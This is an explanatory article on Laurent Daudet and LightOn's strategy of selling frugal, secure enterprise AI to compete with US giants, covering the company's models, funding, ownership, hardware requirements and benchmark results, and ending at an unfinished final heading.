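# Laurent Daudet on how smaller European AI companies can compete with US giants

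## Daudet, LightOn and the gap with US companies

Laurent Daudet is a French physicist who in 2016 co-founded LightOn, a Paris company that sells artificial intelligence software to businesses and public bodies. As its co-chief executive, he argued that a small European company should sell economical, secure AI fitted to what businesses need rather than compete to build the largest models. The technology is the large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

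Daudet studied physics at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and took a doctorate in applied mathematics in Marseille. He became professor of physics at Université Paris Cité, working on signal processing, information theory and the physics of waves. The OECD's profile *Laurent Daudet*, written while he was on full-time leave to run LightOn, credits him with more than 200 scientific publications. LightOn's French *Document d’enregistrement* (2024), filed before its stock market listing, lists him as *directeur général délégué*, or deputy chief executive, under his co-founder Igor Carron, but in an English press release of the same month, LightOn (2024) presented the two men as co-CEOs.

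Daudet left his operational role at LightOn on 1 September 2025 to return to academic life. LightOn (2025) announced that he would head a new Strategic Council to guide the company's long-term direction, keep his board seat and remain a significant shareholder. In October 2026, LightOn's *Investors* page still listed him on the board and two of its committees. The page does not mention the Strategic Council, so it is uncertain whether he still heads it, or whether it continued under the new chief executive, whose arrival LightOn (2026) announced in July. When Daudet made his case about European strategy, he was a manager and part-owner of a company that sells what he recommends.

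### From an optical chip to language models

LightOn began with hardware. In an undated interview with the telecoms company Orange, Daudet recalled that the four founders had been studying how machine learning could improve computational imaging, and ended up inventing a new method of calculation and their own processor. This optical processing unit handled data with light instead of electric current. LightOn was therefore selling speed with low energy use well before it had a language model. French Tech Journal's *La Machine Special Edition*, an outside reading of LightOn's 2024 prospectus, places the device in a data center in 2017 and in a pilot project in a French supercomputer in 2021. It finds little evidence that the device, which LightOn has since abandoned, ever became a business.

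LightOn says it turned to language models in 2020. Daudet told Orange that the trigger was GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year and which could solve tasks nobody had trained it for. French Tech Journal reports instead that LightOn started building language models to show what its optical chip could do. Both accounts may be true. The supercomputer pilot came after the reported turn, which suggests that LightOn worked on optical chips and language models at the same time for a while.

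The first product of the turn was PAGnol, a French-language model from 2021 with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. This process repeats over billions of words. Running the finished model does not change the parameters and needs only one pass of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces. Training therefore has a very large one-time cost, and each request to the finished model adds a small one.

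Training PAGnol took a modest amount of computing. Launay, Tommasone and colleagues (2021), in *PAGnol*, describe a single pass through 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on Jean Zay, a public French supercomputer, in collaboration with the research institute Inria. This used 3 petaflop-days, the amount of computing a machine performing a million billion operations per second does in three days. An earlier French model, 13 times smaller, had used as much. The team could train a larger model with the same computing by stopping early, since a large model stopped before it reaches its limit performs better than a small one trained to its limit.

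The same paper has a measurement that bears directly on the gap with the US. The team fitted a curve relating a model's prediction error $L$ to the compute $C$ (computing power) spent on training it:

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

They found $\alpha = 0.036$ for French, against 0.050 in earlier work on English. Ten times the compute would lower the error by about 8 percent in French and 11 percent in English. The comparison is shaky, because the two studies used different data, code and hardware, and the French fit used only the smaller models. But the low exponents show why frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, need so much compute in any language. At the English rate, halving the error would take about a million times the compute.

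### How much did LightOn train itself?

LightOn's work is harder to trace after PAGnol. The company says its work in early 2022 included Lyra-fr, a French model with 10 billion parameters, and a part in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter research model that more than 1,000 researchers built together. In March 2023, LightOn (2023) announced Mini, a 40-billion-parameter model that it said it had pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens, mostly from the public web. (Pre-training is the first and by far the most expensive stage of training.) Daudet also told Orange about the company's "own model", which he said had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion words.

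Those are also the dimensions of Falcon-40B. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) attributes that model to the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the paper's summary doesn't mention LightOn. In its 2024 filing, LightOn also attributed Falcon-40B to the institute and reported that the model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 500 billion words. None of these documents identifies Mini as Falcon-40B, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

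LightOn's people worked on Falcon. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Falcon's training data, lists nine researchers, five of them affiliated with LightOn. LightOn also had a business line, Forge, that supplied tools and advice to customers who wanted their own model. One Forge customer, an unnamed research institute in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, ended up with a model of more than 100 billion parameters. French Tech Journal found that almost all of LightOn's revenue from custom models came from a single client. Most likely, LightOn contributed much of the know-how to models that an Abu Dhabi institute owned and paid to train.

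A company of LightOn's size could not have afforded to train Falcon-40B on its own. The model has about 27 times as many parameters as PAGnol and was trained on about 31 times as much text. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so Falcon-40B needed roughly 800 times as much. The team trained the Falcon series on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 A100s, the Nvidia chips that were then standard for training. LightOn says Forge customers found and paid for their own computing power.

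From July 2023 the company's main model was Alfred. LightOn made it by fine-tuning Falcon-40B, which means training that existing model further on a much smaller set of data to suit it to particular tasks. LightOn could do this because Falcon is an open-weight model, whose parameters the institute had published for others to run and adapt. One technique LightOn used was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training favors the kind they prefer. LightOn still described Falcon as the "backbone" of a later version of Alfred. In the summer of 2024 it switched to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from the US company Meta.

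| Model | Date | Parameters | Who trained the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAGnol | 2021 | 1.5 billion | LightOn, with Inria |
| Lyra-fr | early 2022 | 10 billion | LightOn |
| Mini | March 2023 | 40 billion | LightOn, by its own account |
| Alfred, first version | July 2023 | 40 billion | Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon-40B) |
| Alfred V3 | summer 2024 | 8 billion | Meta (Llama 3) |

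LightOn explained the last step by saying that a smaller model fits on cheaper machines, so customers can give it to more of their staff. The smaller model does cost less to run, but it took more compute to train. Meta had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many as Falcon-40B received, so by the same rough rule it took three times the compute despite having a fifth of the parameters. The savings LightOn could offer its customers in 2024 depended on heavy spending by a US company that had chosen to give the model away.

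According to the 2024 press release, LightOn had "designed 12 Large Language Models" in four years. The twelve include Alfred, so not all of them were trained from scratch. LightOn still develops its own models, however. In January 2026 it released LightOnOCR-2, which turns documents into searchable text and has only 1 billion parameters (LightOn, 2026).

### What the company sells

LightOn's main product since 2023 has been Paradigm, a software platform that applies a language model to a customer's own documents. The default model in 2024 was Alfred, but customers could choose another.

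Most of the value comes from retrieval. When an employee types a question, the software searches the organization's files for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages and cites the source so that the employee can check it. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so when a contract or a manual changes, the customer replaces the file without retraining the model. Fine-tuning is optional, for customers with unusual vocabulary or tasks. It helps explain why installation can take from a few hours to a few weeks, by LightOn's estimate.

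Paradigm can run in a customer's private cloud or on-premises, meaning on machines the customer physically controls, which can be cut off from the internet. LightOn also hosts an entry-level version itself. The aerospace group Safran tried the hosted version on non-confidential research papers and patents, and planned to bring the system onto its own servers for regular use. When Paradigm runs on-premises, neither the documents nor the questions leave the building. The questions can be as revealing as the documents, since they show what a company is working on.

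Under this arrangement, customers also pay to run Paradigm, so LightOn needs few chips of its own, and a model that needs less computing saves customers money directly. The company was shifting its focus further toward search by September 2026, according to Quartr's *LightOn H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

### The size of the gap

US companies now build on a much larger scale than the Falcon project. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, a site of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, as the largest in operation in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4,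 but an error of that size would change little here. In separate data, Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a European company that took two years to match today's largest site would finish with about a tenth of the new record.

The money is just as lopsided. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is around thirteen years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, $17 billion. Not all of it is firmly owed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion is conditional or open to termination, and that some payments run to 2045. Anthropic's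 liquidity, $146.6 billion at the end of September 2026, is the better measure of what it can do now.

LightOn held €8.9 million in cash in the middle of 2025, according to its *Results for the six-month period ended 30 June 2025* (2025). The dates are more than a year apart, but the ratio is above ten thousand to one. Before its listing, LightOn planned to put 40 percent of the roughly €10 million it hoped to raise into technology, including new features, specialized models and computing power for research. That sum, about €4 million, would not be enough to compete at Anthropic's level. Nolan reports that even Anthropic slipped back into an operating loss in the third quarter, mainly because of the high cost of computing power bought at short notice.

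LightOn had 26 employees at the end of 2023. By June 2025 it had 52, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) H1 2025 TU earnings summary* (2025). Its research and development team had 22 people in late 2024, and LightOn listed the difficulty of attracting and keeping talent among the risks to its growth in its filing. In the first half of 2025, it spent €3.0 million on an average of 50 employees, or about €120,000 a year for each. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' charitable donations, which is several hundred times LightOn's payroll for half a year.

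## What Daudet argued between 2022 and 2025

Daudet never set out his strategy in one place. It has to be pieced together from two short articles, a handful of interviews and his remarks as co-CEO in LightOn's press releases. In print he hardly discussed hiring, and he seems never to have compared LightOn in any detail with Mistral AI, its much larger French rival. There are also recordings of two appearances. In November 2024 he went on the French news channel BFM Business and confirmed LightOn's stock market listing, according to National Technology News' *LightOn becomes Europe's first genAI start-up to launch IPO*. Euronext, which runs the Paris stock exchange, filmed an interview with him around the AI Action Summit of February 2025. The published descriptions of both recordings are only a few lines long.

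### Access to chips

Daudet's fullest statement on computing is *Cloud souverain*, an article in the online review of the French think tank Terra Nova. It appeared on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daudet was replying to the telecoms executive Thomas Reynaud, who had called for European sovereignty over the cloud and data, meaning control by European states or companies over the suppliers they rely on. Daudet agreed that Europe depended more and more on foreign, mostly American, cloud companies, and he backed a European cloud and a "Buy European Act".

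Daudet also argued that building data centers is not enough, because computing equipment is not a commodity and the choice of chips matters. The largest language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the ones powerful enough. The US had just barred exports of the best GPUs to China, which he took as a sign of how much they differed from ordinary processors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had rented out such GPUs for two years, he wrote, while European cloud companies offered none. LightOn therefore ran its customers' models on an American cloud.

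His other example was BLOOM, an open research model trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The French state paid for the training, which Daudet said cost the equivalent of several million euros. But French cloud companies could not run the finished model for French businesses, because its 176 billion parameters alone fill the memory of several top GPUs.

Daudet thought it made sense for European cloud companies in a competitive market to stop at mid-range servers, since by the usual rule of thumb a fifth of the possible range covers four-fifths of demand. But a sovereign cloud limited to those servers would shut out the most advanced AI. He thought the fix was technically simple, mostly a matter of buying hardware, and he expected growing demand to cover the considerable extra cost. He gave no figures for this, and other companies would have been risking their money.

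Two years later the dependence had only partly eased. In the press release that opened its share offer, LightOn (2024) credited its record in building models to European supercomputers and the computing power of "cloud giants". The same release describes a partnership under which Orange Business offers Paradigm on Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers in its French data centers. Better supply may explain this change, but so may smaller models, since LightOn's default model by then had 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as BLOOM.

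### More frugal models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled the industry with a model that appeared to match OpenAI's. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding research before the final training run. A week earlier, OpenAI and its partners had presented Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the US. In AFP's *DeepSeek shock shows Europe not out of AI race*, Daudet was one of several European experts encouraged by the contrast. He said the new technology should lead to models that needed fewer GPUs, less energy and less cash, and that "to innovate, you don't need $500 billion". He expected a place for "more frugal models", which he thought could match larger ones, especially on business tasks. Days later, in a statement from LightOn (2025), he said that the "frantic race for power" was no longer the only path, and that relevant and accessible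 tools mattered more than raw performance.

In 2022 Daudet wanted Europe to be able to run the most powerful AI available, and in 2025 he said businesses could do without it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because he was mostly talking about different purchases. In 2022 he was asking for access to good chips, which a company can rent to run an existing model. Stargate's $500 billion was for frontier-scale data centers. A company can need a few of Nvidia's best chips without needing a hundred thousand. Even a frugal model needs some, and Daudet warned in a later article that the GPU servers for running a model "may become large" when many people use it at once.

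In 2022 Daudet rejected the logic of serving 80 percent of needs with mid-range equipment, but by 2025 he was recommending much the same logic for models. His view of BLOOM had moved in this direction earlier. In the article, the problem with BLOOM was that French clouds were too weak to run it. In his interview with Orange, which probably dates from 2023, he called it a magnificent research project that had not been designed for use in companies. He most likely changed his view because smaller open models had become much better, which weakened the case for running giant ones.

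Daudet said how large a "frugal" model should be only in an interview about the state of AI at the end of 2025, which Reltgen published as *Generative AI in 2025* (2026) for the French think tank Renaissance Numérique. By then Daudet had left LightOn's management and was executive director of normalesup.ai. He said that most business needs don't call for a model with 500 billion parameters and that the "sweet spot" is around 40 to 50 billion, but he cited no tests. In its October 2024 filing, LightOn had described the number of parameters as a compromise between performance and ease of installation, and it had chosen 8 billion. Daudet's later figure is five to six times as high. A machine that can run a model with 50 billion parameters costs a good deal more than one that can run a model with 8 billion, so he uses "frugal" loosely.

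He also explained that such models can be made by distillation, in which engineers train a small model to reproduce the performance of a larger one. The small model keeps much of the larger one's ability and costs less to run. Somebody has to train the large model first, and Daudet expected that work to continue. Asked whether progress in language models was about to stall, he told Reltgen that the laws of scaling still held and that scaling had "a bright future". His advice to build frugal models therefore suits companies that follow the frontier, and it works as long as somebody else keeps paying to advance the frontier and lets others learn from the results.

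In the same answer he pointed out that AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, may call a model dozens or hundreds of times. A cheaper model then saves money on every call. But total computing goes up, which increases the need for the chips he had written about in 2022.

### The chassis and the motor

Nicolas Gaudemet, AI chief of the consultancy Onepoint, told AFP that DeepSeek's release could also lead to a price war. That would hurt companies that depend on selling models, but LightOn had less to fear because its business was different. Daudet described its job as building the "chassis" of a usable vehicle around the "motor" of an AI model. The chassis is whatever a business needs to use the model securely and adapt it to its own work. Cheaper models would therefore make the whole product cheaper.

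He developed the image in *Generative AI and Innovation*, an undated article that he must have written before September 2025, because he signed it as co-CEO. He wrote that a generic model is "merely a raw engine" and listed four things to build on top of it.

The first is infrastructure. A company whose rules forbid sending data to an outside provider has to run the model on its own servers and guess how many it needs. Too few servers make employees wait for answers, and extra servers waste money.

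The next layer is retrieval, the search through the customer's own documents. Daudet considered it simple in principle but hard in practice, because real documents contain tables, graphs and odd layouts, and a single question may take several calls to the model. For compliance, the software has to track where data came from so that auditors can check it, and it must show each employee only what their role allows. Without such controls, a system that searches every file could show a trainee the payroll. Finally, somebody has to maintain the system: watch for failures, make sure that people review important decisions and bring in newer models without interrupting the service.

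A customer could try to do all this alone, since anyone can download open models such as Llama or Qwen. Daudet conceded that a company with plenty of skilled engineers might manage. He argued that others could build a prototype fairly easily, but that a dependable system takes a long time to build, so buying one is less risky. If he is right, integration is scarcer than models, and a small company can do it without a supercomputer.

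Open models let LightOn change the model behind its platform, but large competitors can do the same, which weakens Daudet's argument. He made a decent case for buying a platform instead of building one, but that is not yet a reason to buy it from a small European firm.

He came closer to such a reason when he told Orange how LightOn differed from ChatGPT. He said businesses that used ChatGPT had no idea what they would have to pay at the end of the month, whereas LightOn sold a software license. He also said LightOn's customers keep control of their data, which is the stronger point, at least for a bank or a hospital. A fixed license fee makes one bill predictable, but a customer that runs the model itself also pays for electricity, and for servers whether or not employees use them, so its total costs can be high even if they are predictable.

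Daudet was less consistent about what kind of business LightOn is. He told Orange that its business model was "still based on software licensing". In the later interview with Reltgen, he said that LightOn's business was mainly consulting because companies need guidance above all. He explained that somebody has to study how employees work before deciding what to automate. The difference matters for a small company because it can sell the same software to another customer at little extra cost, while each consulting project takes up more of its employees' time.

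### The plan LightOn gave investors

The October 2024 filing sets out the strategy of LightOn as a whole. The company planned to concentrate on banking and insurance, defense, health care, industry and the public sector. Organizations in these fields handle a lot of data and have strict confidentiality rules, so they have the most to gain from running a model on their own machines.

Much of the filing concerns sovereignty, a word LightOn used in several senses. One was customers' control of their own data and know-how. Another was legal: LightOn argued that a French supplier differs from companies subject to foreign rules, and that customers who use outside servers should consider where they are, since US authorities can demand data under laws such as the CLOUD Act of 2018. LightOn also claimed a technological advantage, because suppliers of closed models can impose updates that worsen a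 customer's results, while users of open models can refuse an update or return to an earlier version.

These are real benefits, and none of them requires a European model. LightOn could therefore offer them even though its default model at the time was an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3. But its use of Llama is harder to reconcile with the filing's claim to "cultural sovereignty". LightOn observed that 93 percent of GPT-3's training data came from English texts and warned of American influence on the answers. It said its own models avoided the problem because it trained them in several languages. But further training can only partly change a model that a US company has already trained.

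LightOn relied heavily on larger partners to reach customers. Orange Business had about 30,000 corporate clients and Hewlett Packard Enterprise 27,000, and both would sell Paradigm along with their own servers or hosting. LightOn wanted to have representatives in four European countries and an office in the Middle East by the end of 2025, and then expand to Singapore and North America.

In July 2024, LightOn had four customers and €0.9 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its active subscriptions. It aimed to roughly double ARR by the end of that year, then reach €6 million by the end of 2025 and €35 million by the end of 2027, almost six times the 2025 target. Partners were expected to bring in about two-thirds of the 2027 ARR. The company aimed for total revenue of about €40 million in 2027, five times its 2023 revenue of €8 million, which came mostly from custom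 models.

### French and European money

LightOn could not fund this growth from its revenue, and Daudet presented a stock market listing as part of the strategy. In October 2024 he told Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, that a listing would keep the company independent of venture capital funds. He said generative AI startups that took venture capital often had to look outside Europe for more money. LightOn wanted to stay French and was betting that "French and European capital" would be enough. He also expected an advantage from being first, since ChatGPT had taught the public what the technology was. LightOn later advertised its listing as Europe's first in generative AI, although Sifted mentions that a British company, GenIP, had listed in London earlier that October.

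The offer raised €11.9 million in November 2024, or about €10.2 million after costs. LightOn (2024) reported that 6,379 individuals bought 65 percent of the new shares, which comes to about €1,200 each. Institutions put in €4.2 million, of which €3 million came from one Spanish investor, Axon Partners Group, and only about €1.2 million from all the others combined. The sale supports Daudet's claim that a company like LightOn can raise European money, but it shows how little professional investors were willing to add.

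The four founders kept their independence. After the sale, they held 47.9 percent of the shares but 53 percent of the votes, because shares held for at least two years carry double voting rights. Daudet's stake was worth about €10.4 million at the offer price.

His account of French and European capital leaves out the Chinese technology group Huawei, which owned 11.31 percent of LightOn before the listing, according to the filing, and was the only outside investor with more than 5 percent. French Tech Journal calls Huawei the company's other main benefactor, alongside the French state and the EU, which had supported LightOn with grants, tax credits and repayable advances. LightOn's announcement of the results groups all the earlier investors on one line, and their total number of shares is unchanged. If Huawei kept its shares, it still had about 9 percent of the company and 10 percent of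 the votes, with roughly twice as many shares as Axon.

So Daudet's description is more accurate for the newly raised money than for the company's ownership as a whole. The practical risk is probably small, because a minority shareholder has no access to documents on a customer's own servers and the founders can outvote it. But LightOn was selling independence from foreign powers to defense customers such as the French Space Command, and those customers had good reason to ask about a Chinese stake of that size.

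### Talent, regulation and larger rivals

In February 2025 LightOn joined OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European companies, universities and computing centers that set out to build open models in many languages with support from the European Commission. In LightOn's announcement, Daudet said that Europe has the "talent and resources necessary" to take a leading position in AI, and he asked European leaders for a coordinated approach. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had just told AFP that Europe has many skilled people, but he called it a "tragedy" that, given that talent, DeepSeek had not come from there.

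Daudet did not explain how a small company could recruit the talent available in Europe. According to the filing, LightOn planned to hire about 50 people by the end of 2027 and to attract them with shares or options, remote work, difficult technical problems and access to some of the greatest computing power in Europe. The computing power matters because even a company with a frugal strategy needs large machines to interest researchers.

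In the same announcement, Daudet called the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, a "true catalyst for innovation" toward trustworthy AI. A few months earlier, LightOn's filing for investors had listed the act among the company's risks, Sifted reports, since it could add to LightOn's costs and restrict its markets. Both statements can be true. A law that requires companies to keep records and control access creates business for a supplier that has built those functions into its product, which is how Daudet treated regulation in his article on the four layers. But the law is also a burden when it applies to the supplier's own models. Whether LightOn gains on balance depends on how much customers will pay for compliance, and Daudet gave no estimate.

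A week after the listing, Reuters published Vifflin and Marchandon's *France's LightOn targets secure AI growth in Europe and Middle East*, in which Daudet said the challenge was fierce competition from much larger companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, so he counted Mistral among the larger rivals even though it is also French. His answer in that interview was to look for international distribution partners, in line with the company's plan.

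He also saw an advantage in being European. LightOn was considering Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among other countries, and he told Reuters that a European company could stay neutral there in the "war of the giants" between the Americans and the Chinese. LightOn's partner Orange saw similar demand at home. Its AI chief, Steve Jarrett, told Vifflin and Marchandon that some customers preferred to run models in an Orange data center rather than a public cloud, either because of regulations or by their own choice.

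Claiming neutrality may well help LightOn against OpenAI, though the Huawei stake makes the claim harder to defend. It helps much less against Mistral, which can also present itself as French. Vifflin and Marchandon do note that Mistral, unlike LightOn, had taken money from US companies. A buyer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi would have to care a good deal about its supplier's shareholders for that to outweigh Mistral's greater size.

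## Whether small models can do the work of large ones

A GPU has to hold a model's parameters in memory while the model runs, and in the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes. BLOOM, the model that French cloud companies could not run in 2022, has 176 billion parameters:

$$176 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 352\ \text{GB}$$

Nvidia's H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 GB. Four of them hold 320 GB, so BLOOM needs at least five.

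| Parameters | Example | Memory | 80 GB GPUs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | the size Daudet called unnecessary for most businesses | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 176 billion | BLOOM | 352 GB | 5 |
| 50 billion | top of Daudet's "sweet spot" | 100 GB | 2 |
| 40 billion | first version of Alfred | 80 GB | 1, completely full |
| 8 billion | Alfred V3 | 16 GB | 1 |
| 1 billion | LightOnOCR-2 | 2 GB | 1 |

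These are minimums. The GPU also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this amount grows with the number of users and the length of their documents, so in practice a 40-billion-parameter model needs a second GPU. Engineers can halve the memory the parameters take up by storing each one in one byte instead of two, usually with a small loss of quality.

A bank that runs its model on-premises pays for the whole machine, so it bears the full cost of needing five GPUs instead of one. A model with a billion parameters would fit on an ordinary desktop graphics card. How much quality the bank gives up by using a smaller model depends on the task. Small models do well at finding the right passage and reading a scanned page, two tasks on which LightOn has published research.

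### Search

LightOn helped develop ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a model that turns text into numbers for sorting or searching rather than writing text. Its base version has 149 million parameters. According to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), it was the first encoder to beat DeBERTaV3-base, released in 2021, on a set of language tests called GLUE, and it processed short texts twice as fast. Both models are small, so the result doesn't show how ModernBERT compares with large language models. ModernBERT is relevant here mainly because LightOn's search models are built on it.

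Most search models condense each passage into one vector, a list of numbers, and compare it with the vector for the question. Chaffin and Sourty (2025), in *PyLate*, describe the alternative that LightOn uses, which keeps a vector for every token. For a question $Q$ with token vectors $q_i$ and a document $D$ with token vectors $d_j$, the score is

$$S(Q,D)=\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\max_{j}\,(q_i\cdot d_j)$$

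For each token of the question, the software finds the closest token in the document, then adds up the similarities. A long contract with one relevant clause can score well this way, whereas a single vector for the whole contract would mix that clause in with everything else. But the index is much larger, though Chaffin and Sourty cite a technique that halves it without hurting the results.

LightOn's GTE-ModernColBERT, from 2025, scored 54.89 on BEIR, a collection of search tests that measures how well a model ranks relevant documents in its top ten. The previous best model of this type scored 53.79. Training took under two hours on eight H100s, because the team started from an existing search model and used a stronger model's scores as a guide. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues retested the model in *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), and it came eleventh of thirteen. Their own LateOn, which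 also has 149 million parameters, came first with 57.22, against 56.70 for a rival four times its size. When they removed test material that overlapped with training data, LateOn's lead over that rival grew from 0.5 points to 1.7. But even the largest of the thirteen models has only about 600 million parameters.

LightOn (2025) reported that a sister model, Reason-ModernColBERT, which has 150 million parameters, beat every model of up to 7 billion on BRIGHT, a test in which finding the right document takes reasoning as well as matching words. The company claimed a win over a model with 8 billion parameters only on questions from the Stack Exchange websites.

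The same model later did well on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of 830 questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each question is meant to take a person more than two hours. LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 79.52 percent accuracy with LightOn's search model, against 74.10 percent with the next best search model in the same standard setup. Accuracy rose to 87.59 percent when GPT-5 could open whole documents. GPT-5 still planned the searches and wrote the answers, so the small model improved the large model's results but did not replace it.

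Two months later, LightOn came closer to replacing a large model. It says that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, using a newer LightOn search model the same size as its earlier one, matched the original result of GPT-5 paired with an 8-billion-parameter search model. Better search had made up for a weaker language model, which is useful to a customer who can't send documents to OpenAI. But gpt-oss-120b still has about 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it.

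### Reading scanned pages

LightOnOCR-2 is LightOn's 1-billion-parameter model for turning scans into text. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) reports that the model scored 83.2 on OlmOCR-Bench, which checks transcriptions of 1,403 pages. A 3-billion-parameter rival scored 82.4, the 9-billion-parameter Chandra scored 81.7, and Mistral's commercial service scored 79.1. Most of these scores have a margin of error of 0.9 points, so LightOnOCR-2 is best described as level with the leading models, though much smaller.

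The team left out one of the benchmark's eight categories, which rewards a model for omitting headers, footers and page numbers. LightOnOCR-2 scores 19.7 there, and counting it would lower the average to about 75. The omission is defensible, since archivists usually want the whole page and a blank output would get full marks in that category. The last stage of training is a bigger reason for caution, because it rewarded the model for passing tests modeled on the benchmark's own. On a second benchmark, OmniDocBench, a Chinese model of about the same size made fewer errors in English and less than half as many in Chinese. LightOn's model is also unreliable on handwriting and weak outside the Latin alphabet.

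Speed is its clearest advantage. On one H100 it processed 5.71 pages a second, compared with 1.70 for Chandra. A million pages would take about two days instead of a week.

Larger models have since scored higher. Chandra 2, with 5 billion parameters, averages 84.9 on the same seven categories, according to the developer's figures in Codesota's *olmOCR-Bench*. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 87.6, but this apparently covers all eight categories, so it is not directly comparable with 83.2.

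LightOnOCR-2 also depends on large models. The part that processes the page image comes from Mistral, and the part that generates the text comes from Qwen3, by the Chinese company Alibaba. For most of the training data, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters transcribed the pages, and LightOn trained its model to reproduce those transcriptions, which is the distillation Daudet described. The training used 96 H100 GPUs, with time on the Jean Zay supercomputer.

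LightOn (2026) built the model into Paradigm in January. Daudet had left the company's management four months earlier, so LightOnOCR-2 and LateOn are evidence for his idea but not results from his time in charge. The first two search models date from when he was co-CEO.

### Specialists against general models

LightOn ran most of these tests itself, on narrow tasks. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere made a broader comparison in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026). They generated 1,475 pages of material such as invoices, medical records, contracts and shipping documents. Each page came in three versions, one clean, one digitally degraded and one captured under realistic conditions, for example with a phone. They tested 58 models, though not LightOn's.

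Two small specialized models outscored much larger general ones. WeVisDoc-2B, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 73.7 out of 100, four points more than a general model with 27 billion. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 75.6, compared with 70.1 for Kimi K2.6, a general model with a trillion. Size was a poor predictor of scores even within one family. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 averaged 69.8 with 4 billion parameters and 66.7 with 397 billion.

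But a general model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had the best average, 79.7. The best specialist, TeleOCR, was ahead on clean pages with 87.2 but fell to 69.1 on realistic ones. General models lost about 9 points on average from clean pages to realistic ones, while specialists lost 13 to 14. That difference matters to an insurer whose customers photograph their receipts. The researchers generated the pages artificially, so the exact ranking may not carry over to a real archive, but the result is a warning to any company whose main asset is a specialized model, because general models get better at reading documents with every release.

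The result is more encouraging for customers. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, averaged 77.6, two points below the leader. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes 54 GB and fits on one GPU. Daudet's "sweet spot" of 40 to 50 billion parameters looks larger than this kind of work requires.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 GPU hours used for V3's full training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took almost all of those hours, running on 2,048 GPUs for just under two months. The figure excludes the earlier research and the further training that turned V3 into R1, the model that caused the shock.

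Within those limits, the saving was real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many GPU hours (30.84 million) on better chips and performed no better. V3's total still fits the known relation between model size, data and computing. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) shows that standard formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model of its design. Much of the saving comes from mixture of experts, an architecture in which each token passes through only a small part of the model.

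This architecture reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part of the model, so all of it has to stay loaded. V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as BLOOM. Storing them takes 17 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each at two bytes per parameter, or nine at one byte. A cloud company with many users can keep those GPUs busy and serve each user cheaply, but a single customer running V3 on-premises has to buy all of them.

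DeepSeek's results support part of what Daudet inferred. They showed that a skilled team can come close to the frontier with a tenth of the usual computing, and that innovation does not require $500 billion. But V3 is a large model, so it does not show that small models can match large ones. This kind of training also remained beyond LightOn's reach. The final run alone would have cost about half of what LightOn netted from its share offer, not counting the failed attempts that come first. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. That fits Daudet's 2022 article on access to chips better than his 2025 remarks on frugality.

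### Cheap models from large companies

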